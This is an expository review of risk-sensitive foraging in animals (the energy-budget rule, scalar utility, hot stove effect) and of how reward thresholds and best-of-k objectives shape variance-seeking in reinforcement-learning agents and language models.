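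Two-scale search also evolves in simulations. In *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (Bhandari, Yazidi and colleagues, 2026), each simulated forager inherited a list of 30 step lengths and lists of speeds and turning angles. It moved around a grid and ate food that didn't grow back. After 1,500 generations, the step-length lists contained mostly short steps and a few long ones. Bhandari and colleagues fitted two models to the resulting paths, a Lévy walk and an intermittent search that switches between wandering locally and traveling straight. The intermittent model fitted better for every grid size and arrangement of food, including all 30 runs on the grid where they repeated the experiment.

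The intermittent model often fit only slightly better than the Lévy model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the intermittent model scored above 0.99 everywhere, and the Lévy model usually scored above 0.95. A researcher who tried only the Lévy model would have been satisfied with it. This is a reason for caution about the field data, because Sims and colleagues compared the Lévy pattern mainly with simple random movement, not with a mixture of two scales.

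The simulation can't show that scarcity alone leads to this kind of search, because Bhandari and colleagues built a preference for new ground into the fitness score. They multiplied a forager's energy efficiency by the fraction of its visits that were to new squares, which acts much like an exploration bonus. When they removed that factor and ran evolution again, the intermittent model still fitted better in all six environments, though they did this only once in each. The remaining score compared the energy a forager gained with the energy it used to move. It favored short steps from the start because it rewarded eating with little movement rather than eating a lot.

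Half the time, the foragers also looked for food up to 60 squares away in each direction and headed for the nearest item. On the smallest grid, their field of view could cover about a third of the area. Switching off their vision after evolution didn't change which model fitted better, but nobody has yet evolved these foragers without it.

### Heavy-tailed exploration in Atari agents

Lévy walks have had a practical influence on reinforcement learning. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) describes an agent that follows the epsilon-greedy rule but repeats each random action n times, with n drawn from a distribution proportional to n^−2. Most of these runs are short, and a few are very long.

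This helps when the reward is far away in one direction. Suppose an agent can only move left or right, and has to move right 20 times in a row. If it chooses at random at each step, it succeeds about once in a million tries. If it picks one action at random and repeats it for a number of steps drawn from the inverse-square distribution, it succeeds about once in 64 tries.

The method doesn't help with the 20-choice task if the correct sequence is an arbitrary mixture of left and right. Dabney and colleagues make a similar point about DeepSea, the grid with a single reward. Their agent did much better than a standard one when the same action always had the same effect, but they expected it to do worse when the effects varied randomly from square to square. The method therefore relies on repeated actions moving the agent in a consistent direction, as holding down a direction key does in many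 video games.

They tested it on the standard set of 57 Atari games with two existing agents, R2D2 and Rainbow. The table gives each agent's median score, where 1 is human level, and its average shortfall on games where it scored below human level.

| Agent and exploration method | Median score | Human shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2, standard | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2, novelty bonus | 11.14 | 0.151 |
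| R2D2, heavy-tailed repeats | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow, standard | 2.03 | 0.139 |
| Rainbow, single random actions | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow, novelty bonus | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow, heavy-tailed repeats | 2.30 | 0.130 |

The fairest comparison for Rainbow is between single and repeated random actions, and repeating them barely improved the median. The reduction in R2D2's shortfall is more impressive because it reflects the games where the agent had been weakest. Novelty bonuses often did better still on the hardest-to-explore games, but they made the agents worse on many others. Random repeats did almost no harm on easy games, since the agent still learned the value of its actions from the real score.

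Dabney and colleagues cite the 1999 theory as inspiration, but none of this depends on it. They found that many distributions of repeat lengths improved exploration. In a simple test with larger rewards farther away, performance peaked at an intermediate exponent. Agents that switched actions too often never reached the large rewards, and agents with an exponent near 1 kept exploring and hardly used what they had learned. The repeats are also part of the training algorithm, so they don't by themselves produce an agent that makes long random journeys.

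### Long steps, gambling and danger

A long step takes a forager from a familiar place to an unknown one, but whether this raises or lowers variance risk depends on how the food is distributed. Suppose half of all valleys hold 20 berries and the other half hold none. A bird that spends the day in one random valley gets either 20 berries or nothing, with an average of 10. Another bird makes long flights between ten valleys and has time to eat only 2 berries in each one that has any. If we ignore the energy used in flight, this bird also averages 10 berries, but it usually gets between 6 and 14, so the long flights lower its variance risk.

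Like the classic foraging models, the models of Lévy walks count only average intake, so they don't give foragers any taste for variance either.

The danger of long steps also depends on the surroundings. Dabney and colleagues note that long repeats would do badly in a grid with mines that immediately end the game. If one square in 500 holds a mine, an agent that crosses 100 new squares in a straight line has about an 18 percent chance of hitting one, while an agent that paces over squares it has already crossed faces no risk. But if a predator is hiding near the forager, a long step away may be the safest move. The mathematics of Lévy walks covers neither case, because it assumes the forager can't die.

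## Variance and survival: when animals gamble on food

A small bird can't feed in the dark, so on a winter evening it needs enough energy to last until morning. If it falls short it dies, however good its average intake has been. Models based only on average intake don't account for this, or for the fact that a bird heading for a shortfall can improve its chances by gambling on a food source with more variable returns.

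In 1981, Stephens turned this idea into the energy-budget rule, under which a forager should avoid variance when its expected intake covers its needs and seek variance when it does not. The rule's mathematics is sound, but animals follow it much less reliably than the first experiments suggested.

### Deriving the rule

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the calculation. Suppose a bird needs reserves of R at nightfall. Its actual reserves by then follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, which measures the spread. The bird survives with probability

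1 − Φ((R − m)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. A lower z therefore means a better chance of survival. If every feeding site offers the same average amount of food, the bird's choice of site affects only s.

Dividing R − m by a larger s moves z toward zero. This lowers z when the bird needs more than it can expect (R > m) and raises z when it needs less (R < m). More spread therefore helps exactly when R exceeds m.

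Suppose the bird expects 30 units of food and needs 35. Raising the spread from 2 to 10 raises its chance of survival from 0.6 to 31 percent. If it needs only 25 units, the same change cuts its chance from 99 to 69 percent. A bird that is short of food should even accept a lower average to get more spread. With an average of 25 and a spread of 10, the bird that needs 35 units has a 16 percent chance of survival, compared with 0.6 percent when the average is 30 and the spread is 2.

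This bird seeks variance risk in order to reduce danger. Choosing the steadier site would look cautious, but it would make death almost certain.

A real bird can also switch feeders during the day. Suppose it has three visits left before dark and needs 7 more seeds to survive. A steady feeder gives 2 seeds a visit, and a variable one gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. Three steady visits yield only 6 seeds, so the bird dies. Three variable visits give it a 50 percent chance of survival, since it needs at least two wins. Its chance rises to 62.5 percent if it tries the variable feeder first and then chooses based on the result. After a win, it needs only 3 more seeds and can get them safely from the steady feeder, while after a loss it has to use the variable feeder twice more and win both times.

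Houston and Rosenström (2023) point out in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that the rule never favors leaving the variable option after a loss. Yet monkeys and people often leave it after a loss and tend to stay with it after a win. In the example, a bird that did this would survive only 25 percent of the time, because it would stop gambling after a loss, when only a win could save it, and keep gambling after a win, when it was already safe.

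Low reserves alone are not a reason to gamble. If a thin bird can expect to find plenty of food before dark, its expected reserves exceed its needs. It is on a positive energy budget and should choose the steady feeder. A fatter bird with little food ahead of it may be on a negative budget. Houston and Rosenström criticize the popular generalization that anyone far from a goal should take risks, because it ignores the difference between low reserves and a negative budget.

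### Small stakes and second thresholds

The rule predicts which option is better but not how much the choice matters. Lim and colleagues measure how much it matters by the difference in survival between a variable option and a certain one with the same average. The table applies their measure to a bird choosing between 30 units for certain and a gamble with a mean of 30 and a spread of 10.

| Units needed | Survival with certain 30 | Survival with gamble | Effect of gambling |
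|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98% | −2 points |
| 25 | 100% | 69% | −31 points |
| 29 | 100% | 54% | −46 points |
| 31 | 0% | 46% | +46 points |
| 35 | 0% | 31% | +31 points |
| 50 | 0% | 2% | +2 points |

The choice matters most to a bird that expects to end the day close to the threshold. A bird far above it will probably survive either way, and one far below it will probably die either way, so natural selection favors neither preference strongly. Lim and colleagues therefore argue that an animal's indifference is evidence against the rule only if the animal was near its threshold.

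That is a fair point, but it makes the rule hard to refute, since few experiments establish how close an animal is to the threshold. Weak selection also permits a preference in the wrong direction without predicting one. Lim and colleagues try to explain such preferences using factors that the simplest model leaves out.

Reproduction can add a second threshold above the one for survival. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive and 35 to breed as well. Let survival be worth 5 points and breeding another 2, the ratio Houston and Rosenström use in their illustration. A certain 30 units is worth 5 points. A gamble between 24 and 36 units is worth 6 on average, because the bird always survives and breeds half the time. A gamble between 5 and 55 units is worth only 3.5, because the bird starves half the time. The bird therefore does best with intermediate variance. Rufous hummingbirds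 have shown this preference, which the one-threshold rule can't explain.

The risk of starving during the day also matters. A bird that could die before dusk may have to avoid variance even on a negative energy budget, especially when its reserves are very low and it still has hours left to feed. As dusk approaches, this risk shrinks, and a bird on a negative budget should again prefer variance.

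These additions are probably realistic, but a model with enough of them can account for an animal avoiding variance, seeking it, or choosing something in between. To test such a model, researchers would have to know the animal's reserves, both thresholds and the time it has left.

### The junco experiments

In 1980, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published the first direct test, on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The same birds preferred a steady reward when they could expect enough food for the day and a variable reward when they couldn't.

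Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test on a related species. Each bird lived in an aviary at 10 °C with ten hours of light, in which it needed about 765 millet seeds a day. It fed freely for the first 90 minutes. Caraco then controlled the rest of its intake:

- On a positive budget, the bird went without food for one hour and then received 120 seeds an hour. Over the rest of the day, that would have come to 900 seeds, and it needed 602.
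- On a negative budget, it went without food for four hours and then received 60 seeds an hour, which would have come to 270.
- On a roughly balanced budget, it went without food for two hours and then received 90 seeds an hour, which would have come to 585.

One feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, such as 4. The other gave a smaller or larger number with equal probability, such as 0 or 8. Each bird first made 12 compulsory visits to each station and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference. Three birds took part at each budget.

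| Energy budget | Tests | Preferred steady | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The switch was very clear, but *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a flaw in the design. To keep each bird at its planned rate of intake, the experimenter made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The variable station therefore varied in delay as well as amount, and animals tend to prefer variable delays for other reasons. The birds waited about twice as long per seed on the negative budget as on the positive one, so the difference in delays could have contributed to the switch.

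The long waits also meant that a win didn't bring the bird closer to meeting its daily needs during the test. A bird might still gamble in the test because gambling works in the wild, but the experiment did not reward it for following the rule.

Caraco and colleagues fixed the problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between an option that always gave three seeds and one that gave either none or six. They preferred the steady option at 19 °C, when three seeds per visit were enough to maintain their weight, but switched to the variable one at 1 °C, when three were not enough. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, considers this the clearest demonstration of the effect.

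### The record since

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the switch. In 2013, Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of these found the predicted change in preference for variable amounts. Bateson describes two failed attempts to produce the switch in starlings by changing how much they ate.

Body size may explain some of the failures. Lim and colleagues note that negative results have tended to come from larger species, which can survive a day with little food more easily than a junco can. The rule assumes that an animal will starve if it doesn't find enough food in time, which may not be true of an animal with ample fat reserves in a laboratory.

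Banerjee and Thaker (2025) report recent support for the theory in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*. They taught 46 wild-caught lizards from southern India that a dish of one color always held two mealworms and a dish of another color held either none or four. Half of the lizards then chose between the dishes every day, while the rest chose every third day and got no food in between. Over 28 opportunities each, lizards in the daily group chose the steady dish an average of 9.9 times and the variable one 7.3 times. Those in the other group chose the steady dish an average of 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times.

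Both preferences were in the direction the rule predicts, but they were mild, at about 58 and 57 percent. The researchers also did not measure the lizards' energy budgets. The two groups ate similar numbers of mealworms over the whole test and their weights changed by similar amounts, even though the hungrier group took almost three times as long. The hungrier lizards may therefore have been far from starving, in which case they had little reason to gamble under the rule.

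*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* gives a more ambiguous result. Four rats moved between two patches that became depleted as they foraged. The variable patch delivered food half as often as the steady one, but two pellets at a time. When travel took 5 seconds, the rats spent less time in the variable patch. When it took 30 seconds, which reduced the food they obtained from about 70 pellets a session to 61, they spent the same time in both.

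When food was scarcer, the rats' tolerance of variance rose, in the direction the rule predicts, but they never came to prefer it. They were in no danger of starving, because the researchers gave them extra food to maintain their weight. The experiment is clearer evidence that uncertainty doesn't cause overstaying, at least in rats. They didn't stay longer in the variable patch, which takes longer to learn about, and they overstayed more as each session went on.

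In mice, hunger had the opposite of the effect the rule is usually taken to predict. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) gave mice two levers. One always delivered a small drop of sugar water. The other delivered a larger drop on only some presses, and at the extreme the drop was eight times as large but came on one press in eight. Mice with free access to food and water pressed both levers equally often. Mice deprived of food or water preferred the safe lever. This preference weakened during the hour-long session as they drank their fill, and in the thirsty mice it disappeared after about 40 minutes.

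Leblond and colleagues say that this falsifies the rule if a deprived animal counts as one on a negative budget. It may not count, because a hungry mouse may still expect enough food. But most of the experiments that support the rule, including the one on lizards, also rely on hunger or reduced feeding, so defenders who reject hunger as a substitute for a negative budget here must also reject it in those experiments.

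The formula is correct for any forager whose success depends only on reaching a fixed threshold, and for a program rewarded only for reaching a set score. The evidence that animals follow it is weak. The best evidence comes from small songbirds in the cold, where the formula should be most likely to apply, but few birds were tested.

Animals also have other ways of dealing with scarcity. Hummingbirds save energy at night by slowing their metabolism, and other species store food. Houston and Rosenström are therefore skeptical of claims that unpredictable habitats lead animals to gamble. One group of researchers argued that chimpanzees should like variance because their food supply is uncertain, while another argued that lemurs should dislike it because Madagascar is so unpredictable. Both groups found the preference they expected, although they drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same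 premise.

### Variable amounts and variable delays

Whether animals avoid or seek variance depends partly on what varies. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies and found that animals usually avoided variance in the amount of food, were sometimes indifferent to it, and always preferred variance in the delay before the food. For example, bumblebees preferred flowers that always held 0.1 microliters of nectar to flowers that held 1 microliter one time in ten. Pigeons preferred a variable wait for water that averaged 15 seconds to a fixed wait of 15 seconds.

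More recent experiments have complicated the pattern for reward amounts. Houston and Rosenström list results from eight species, including pigeons, rats, gorillas, rhesus macaques and humans, in which subjects preferred an even chance of a small or large reward to a guaranteed reward with the same average. Preferences also vary within a species. Macaques have often sought variance in laboratory tests but avoided it when foraging in a large enclosure. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to a gamble when a single cup sometimes hid a reward, but they liked it when one of several cups always hid the reward, even though the odds were the same.

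Animals may prefer variable delays because of how they calculate rates. The long-term rate of a food source is its average amount of food divided by its average time. Bateson suggests that animals instead calculate a rate for each visit and average those rates to get what biologists call the short-term rate.

Suppose one feeder gives a seed after 15 seconds and another gives a seed after either 5 or 25 seconds. Both have the same long-term rate, about 0.067 seeds a second. But an animal that averaged the rates for each delay would value the second feeder at 0.12, the mean of 0.2 and 0.04, almost twice as high as the first. It would be indifferent between the second feeder and one with a fixed delay of about 8.3 seconds. Bateson reports that experiments on starlings supported this kind of prediction quantitatively.

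Averaging the rates from separate meals can also make variable amounts look worse, because a larger meal takes longer to eat. If a bird waits 5 seconds and then spends 1 second on each seed, three seeds give a rate of 0.375 seeds a second. An even chance of zero or six seeds gives rates of 0 and 0.545, which average only 0.27.

This explanation covers both parts of the pattern that Kacelnik and Bateson found. It doesn't explain why some animals seek variance in amounts or why temperature changed the juncos' preferences. It predicts no preference when larger rewards take no longer to consume. Several experiments on bees that varied the sweetness of nectar instead of its volume fit that prediction.

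### Perceiving amounts in proportion

Another explanation starts from Weber's law, the principle that the smallest difference an animal can notice is proportional to the size of what it is judging. Telling 10 seeds from 20 is therefore about as easy as telling 1 from 2. One way to model this is to assume that animals perceive amounts on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling feels like an equal step. On that scale, 3 is halfway between 1 and 9, because 3 is three times 1 and 9 is three times 3. A feeder that gives 1 or 9 seeds equally often then seems only as good as one that always gives 3, the geometric mean, and worse than one that always gives 5, although it also averages 5.

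*Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a direct test. Each black garden ant made eight training visits to drops of sugar water. One scent marked drops of constant strength, and another marked drops that alternated between weak and strong. The ant then chose between the two scents in a Y-shaped maze. The table gives the sugar concentrations in moles per liter.

| Steady drop | Variable drop | Average of variable drop | Geometric mean of variable drop | Ants choosing steady |
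|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 58 of 64 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 48 of 64 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 21 of 40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 28 of 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 13 of 64 |

The geometric mean predicted the ants' choices much better than the ordinary average did. In the second test, most ants turned down a variable drop that was 45 percent sweeter on average. In the third, where the geometric means matched, they showed no overall preference, as the researchers had predicted. The fourth result was weaker than the theory suggests, perhaps because ants don't value sugar concentrations above 1.5 much more than 1.5 itself.

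The ants' apparent indifference in the third result was partly an average of two opposite tendencies. Of the ants that met the steady drop first in training, 71 percent chose it, compared with 35 percent of those that met the variable drop first. This suggests that the order of experience mattered as well as perception.

The ants could have survived more than a week without food, so the energy-budget rule also predicts that they would avoid variance. But it doesn't explain why the preference disappears exactly when the geometric means match. In an earlier experiment, whole colonies of the same species were indifferent between a steady and a variable feeder, so the colony's collective choice may cancel out the bias of individual workers.

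Kacelnik and others developed a version of this idea based on memory, called scalar utility theory. An animal's memory of an amount varies around the true value, with an error proportional to the amount. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percent of the true amount, as researchers have estimated for starlings. A bird compares a feeder that always gives 5 seeds with one that gives 3 or 7 equally often by recalling one visit to each and choosing the feeder with the larger remembered amount. Its memories of 3 are more precise and usually fall below its memories of 5, while its memories of 7 are vaguer and fall below its memories of 5 fairly often. The bird therefore picks the steady feeder about 55 percent of the time.

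If the numbers are delays, the bird prefers the smaller one, and by the same calculation it picks the variable feeder about 55 percent of the time. A single fact about memory would then explain both why animals avoid variable amounts and why they seek variable delays.

Lim and colleagues object that an animal that judged options by a skewed memory would sometimes prefer the option with less food, and that natural selection should eliminate this habit. But most of the ants made this mistake in the second test, so selection may not have eliminated it. Other objections are harder to answer. The theory always predicts that animals will avoid variance in amounts when two outcomes are equally likely and the averages match, but Houston and Rosenström's list contradicts this. In one experiment, pigeons almost never chose the worse of two variable delays, though the theory predicts they would choose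 it at least a quarter of the time. The theory also doesn't explain why need should change an animal's preference.

Scalar utility theory has no better record than the energy-budget rule in the 35 studies that manipulated energy budgets. Lim and colleagues count 8 in which animals consistently avoided variance, as it predicts, and 10 in which animals switched preference with their energy budget, as the rule predicts. In 2000, Shafir proposed a compromise in which need determines the direction of an animal's preference and the size of the variation relative to the average determines its strength. This fits the data better than either theory alone, but like the energy-budget rule, it predicts the wrong direction in many experiments.

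### Learning from small samples

The way an animal learns can also make it avoid variance, even if it perceives everything accurately. Suppose a steady bush gives 1 berry a visit and a variable one gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. A bird keeps visiting the variable bush as long as it has averaged at least 1 berry there, and otherwise leaves for good. Half of such birds will leave after their first visit, about 75 percent within 10 visits, and about 92 percent within 100, even though both bushes average 1 berry a visit.

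The bias arises because a bird that has bad luck with an option stops sampling it and so misses the evidence that would correct its low estimate, while a bird that has good luck keeps sampling until its estimate comes down. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids a pleasantly warm one too. A bird that explored more would look less averse to variance, even if its attitude to variance were the same.

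Experimenters often prevent this effect by making animals try both options, as Caraco did. But recent rewards may still count for more than earlier ones. If so, a bird will overrate the variable bush after a run of empty visits followed by a run of full ones, and underrate it after the reverse. Houston and Rosenström show that a simple learning rule of this kind can produce either preference, depending on the sequence. They recommend that researchers analyze animals' choices in order instead of averaging them, because the competing theories predict different choices after a win or a loss.

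In some models, selection for the highest average intake produces a preference for or against variance as a by-product. A forager that seeks or avoids variance may therefore have learned or evolved under a reward that gave variance no value.

Small samples matter most when the large payoff is rare. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when told the odds, and too little when they learn the odds from experience. A slot machine that pays once in a hundred tries has an 82 percent chance of paying nothing in a player's first 20. Most people who learn about the machine this way will give up on it, even if the prize is large enough to make playing worthwhile.

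## When training rewards make an agent gamble

The energy-budget rule may fit a program better than it fits a bird when the program is rewarded only for reaching a set score, because a designer can make that threshold the only thing that counts.

Rewarding an agent for the best of several attempts can also favor gambling. But agents learn from limited samples, which tends to push them toward steady options. A failed attempt in training is rarely as bad for an agent as death is for a bird.

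### Rewards with a threshold

Suppose a coding agent has to write 20 functions from an instruction with two equally likely meanings. If the agent uses one meaning throughout, either all 20 functions are right or none are. If it uses each meaning for half of the functions, exactly 10 are right. Both approaches average 10 correct functions, so an agent that earned a point for each one would have no reason to prefer either approach.

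If the agent gets a reward only when all 20 functions are right, sticking to one meaning earns the reward half the time and splitting never does. If 10 correct functions are enough, splitting always earns the reward and sticking to one meaning still earns it half the time. Although the agent is only maximizing its average reward, the threshold makes it seek variance in its score when it expects to fall short and avoid variance when it expects to pass.

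*Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (2023) writes this objective as

v(s, α) = P(G > α | s)

Here s is the current situation, G is the total the agent will still collect, and α is the level G has to exceed. The best policy depends on both the agent's situation and how many points it still needs, as *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) shows for a closely related problem. An agent that can't observe its score so far may therefore be unable to gamble at the right moments.

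Rare rewards alone don't make an agent gamble. An agent that maximizes average reward is indifferent between 1 point for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 points. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the agent can't face such a choice, because two methods that succeed equally often also have the same variance. A reward threshold matters only when the reward depends on an underlying quantity, such as the number of correct functions, whose spread the agent can change. Rewards for finishing a task often, but not always, involve this kind of threshold.

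Go offers some evidence from trained agents. The player with more points wins, but AlphaGo and its successors learned from a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, whatever the margin. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that such programs choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by only a few points. This fits the rule, since a player that is likely to win has no reason to take chances for extra points.

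In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program on the score difference instead of wins and losses. After 1.4 million practice games on a small board, it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In several balanced positions, it tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. The program was weaker than a similar one trained on wins and losses, so some of this overreaching may just have been bad play.

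There is less evidence about what win-trained programs do when they are behind. The 2018 paper on SAI reports that they play badly in handicap games, in which one player starts with a large advantage. The rule suggests that this is because, when every move has almost no chance of winning, the program's expected reward is nearly the same for a clever gamble as for a blunder, just as a bird far below its threshold gains little from either feeder.

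### Gambling should fade with skill

Researchers could test this rule during training. Suppose a program needs 70 points to pass a test and can choose between two methods. Scores from both follow a bell curve with the same average, which rises with training, but the steady method has a standard deviation of 5 points and the erratic one has a standard deviation of 15.

| Average score | Passes with steady method | Passes with erratic method |
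|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 25% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 75% |

Under the same reward, a beginner does better with the erratic method and an expert with the steady one. A researcher could train agents to different levels of skill, offer them both methods and then move the pass mark. Agents that followed the rule would switch methods when their average crossed the mark, while agents that had learned a general preference for gambling would keep gambling even when they could pass safely. No published experiment appears to have done this.

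Gambling might not fade if tasks get harder as the agent improves. Many developers drop problems that a language model always solves, because a group of identical results gives the algorithm nothing to compare. The model then keeps training on problems it sometimes fails, and may spend most of its training near or below the threshold. Early habits could also persist because a language model's entropy falls during training, so it tries fewer alternatives.

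Goals in a prompt can encourage gambling too. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play thousands of investment games. When the prompt involved a goal, the models went bankrupt more often and changed their targets more often. An agent that keeps raising its target may never reach the point where it should stop under the rule. But these goals came from prompts rather than training, so the results don't show what a model would learn from a threshold reward.

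### Paying for the best of several attempts

Developers often let a language model try a hard problem several times and keep the best answer. Training can also score the model on the best of its k attempts, a measure usually called pass@k when answers are either right or wrong and max@k when they get graded scores.

This objective rewards variance even without a threshold. Suppose one method always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one attempt, both average 0.5. With two attempts, the first method's best score is still 0.5, but the second's averages 0.75, because both attempts score 0 only a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, even a method that scores 1 one time in twelve and 0 otherwise has an average best score slightly above 0.5.

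An agent can do better still by choosing its second action based on the result of its first. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) analyzes a safe action that almost always scores 0.5 and a risky one that scores 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. Suppose the safe action fails 10 percent of the time, scoring 0, and the agent has two attempts. Using each action once gives an average best score of 0.588. The average rises to 0.608 if the agent starts with the safe action, then gambles if it succeeded or repeats it if it failed.

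An agent with several attempts gambles once it has secured a decent score, because a later failure can't take that score away. The hungry bird should do the opposite, gambling when it is falling short and playing safe once it has enough.

Poiani and colleagues prove that such an agent needs to remember only its best score so far and its running score in the current attempt. They also show that learning the best policy takes about k times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. Having several attempts makes a small chance of a large payoff more valuable, so the agent has to estimate that chance more precisely.

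Multiple attempts also favor variety when the agent doesn't know which option is right. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of two options gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The first option has a 75 percent chance of being the rewarded one. With one attempt, the agent should always choose the first option. With two attempts drawn independently from the same policy, it does best by choosing the first option 75 percent of the time, which raises its chance of finding the rewarded option from 75 to 81 percent.

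If the agent knows which option is right, it should always choose that option, however many attempts it has. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt, and it is highest when p is 1. A reliable policy is therefore still optimal under best-of-k training on a single problem with right and wrong answers, but the training changes how much the agent learns from each problem before its policy becomes reliable.

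Nishimori and colleagues tested their method on simplified Atari games. It kept the agent's choices more varied without an exploration bonus, and scores peaked when the number of attempts in the formula was between 1.2 and 1.4, a small departure from ordinary training. When tested, the agents always took their most likely action, so the higher scores reflect better learning rather than a habit of gambling. On Craftax, a large survival game, the agent reached 11.9 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 9.3 percent for a standard agent and 11.7 percent for one with a bonus for random choices.

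### Results in language models

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) put a language model's answers into groups of k and gave every answer the reward of the best one in its group. A wrong answer can therefore be rewarded when another answer in its group is right. To reduce the role of luck, they later averaged over all possible groups.

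Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem and training uses groups of four. If two answers are right, 79 percent of the possible groups contain a right answer. If five are right, every group does, so all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore shifts training toward problems that the model usually fails. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it steadily raised the chance that at least one of several answers was right, without reducing the accuracy of single answers.

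Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used an explicitly risk-seeking objective:

J = (1/β) × log E[exp(βr)]

Here r is the reward, E is the average, and β sets how strongly the objective favors high rewards. When β is near zero, J is close to the ordinary average, and as β grows, J approaches the highest possible reward. At β = 2, the paper's recommended value, a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1 scores about 0.72, while a guaranteed reward of 0.5 scores 0.5.

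The first test of the risk-seeking objective was a problem with 100 options. The agent started out strongly favoring options near one with a reward of 0.6, while the best option had a reward of 1. Ordinary training got stuck at 0.6, but training with β of at least 4 found the best option. Each option's reward was fixed, so the objective helped the agent search and did not lead it to prefer an uncertain reward.

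Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics. The table gives average scores on six tests for two of them, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each score is the percentage of problems that the model solved in a single attempt or in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Training | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, 32 attempts | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
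| Standard | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Risk-seeking objective | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |

With 32 attempts per problem, both methods solved about 3 to 5 percentage points more problems than standard training, and neither did much worse with one attempt. The risk-seeking objective let the larger model solve more problems but made it slightly less reliable. Eight percent of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, while 3 percent went the other way. Another 3 percent dropped from always solved to usually solved, and 1 percent made the reverse move. With hundreds of attempts, two of the five models still did no better than their untrained versions.

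*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training a model to succeed within several attempts can make its single answers worse. The same network handles every problem, so changes that help with hard problems can interfere with easier ones, and this kind of training gives more weight to the hard ones.

These experiments show that risk-seeking training can widen a model's search, but not that it makes the model prefer gambles elsewhere. With rewards of 0 or 1, the best policy is still to answer correctly every time. A preference for variance is more plausible when answers get graded scores and only the best one counts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a similar objective to train a model while it searches for solutions such as faster programs. Under this objective, a method that usually fails but occasionally produces a very fast program is worth more than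 one that always produces a decent one.

### Why learners come to avoid variance

The way agents learn can also make them avoid gambles. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) described the hot stove effect, which drove most birds away from the variable bush in the earlier example. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that sample an option less after bad luck without abandoning it completely.

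Common learning algorithms are biased against variable payoffs. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) shows that an epsilon-greedy agent ends up choosing an action with a fixed payoff almost all the time when the other actions have the same average payoff with a symmetric spread. In simulations with looser assumptions, the agent still avoided variable payoffs, but less completely.

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) showed in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* how evolution can produce the same bias without selecting for it. Each of their simulated bees made 100 landings in a field of blue and yellow flowers. A small neural network controlled each bee's flight, and the bee's genes determined how the network learned. Bees that collected more nectar had more offspring, and the simulation ran for 500 generations.

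One color of flower always held 0.7 microliters of nectar, while the other held 1 microliter in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colors swapped roles partway through each bee's life, so a bee had to learn quickly. Useful learning evolved in five of ten runs. Then 200 of these bees chose between flowers that always held 0.5 microliters and flowers that held 1 microliter half the time. The averages were equal, but the bees consistently preferred the steady flowers.

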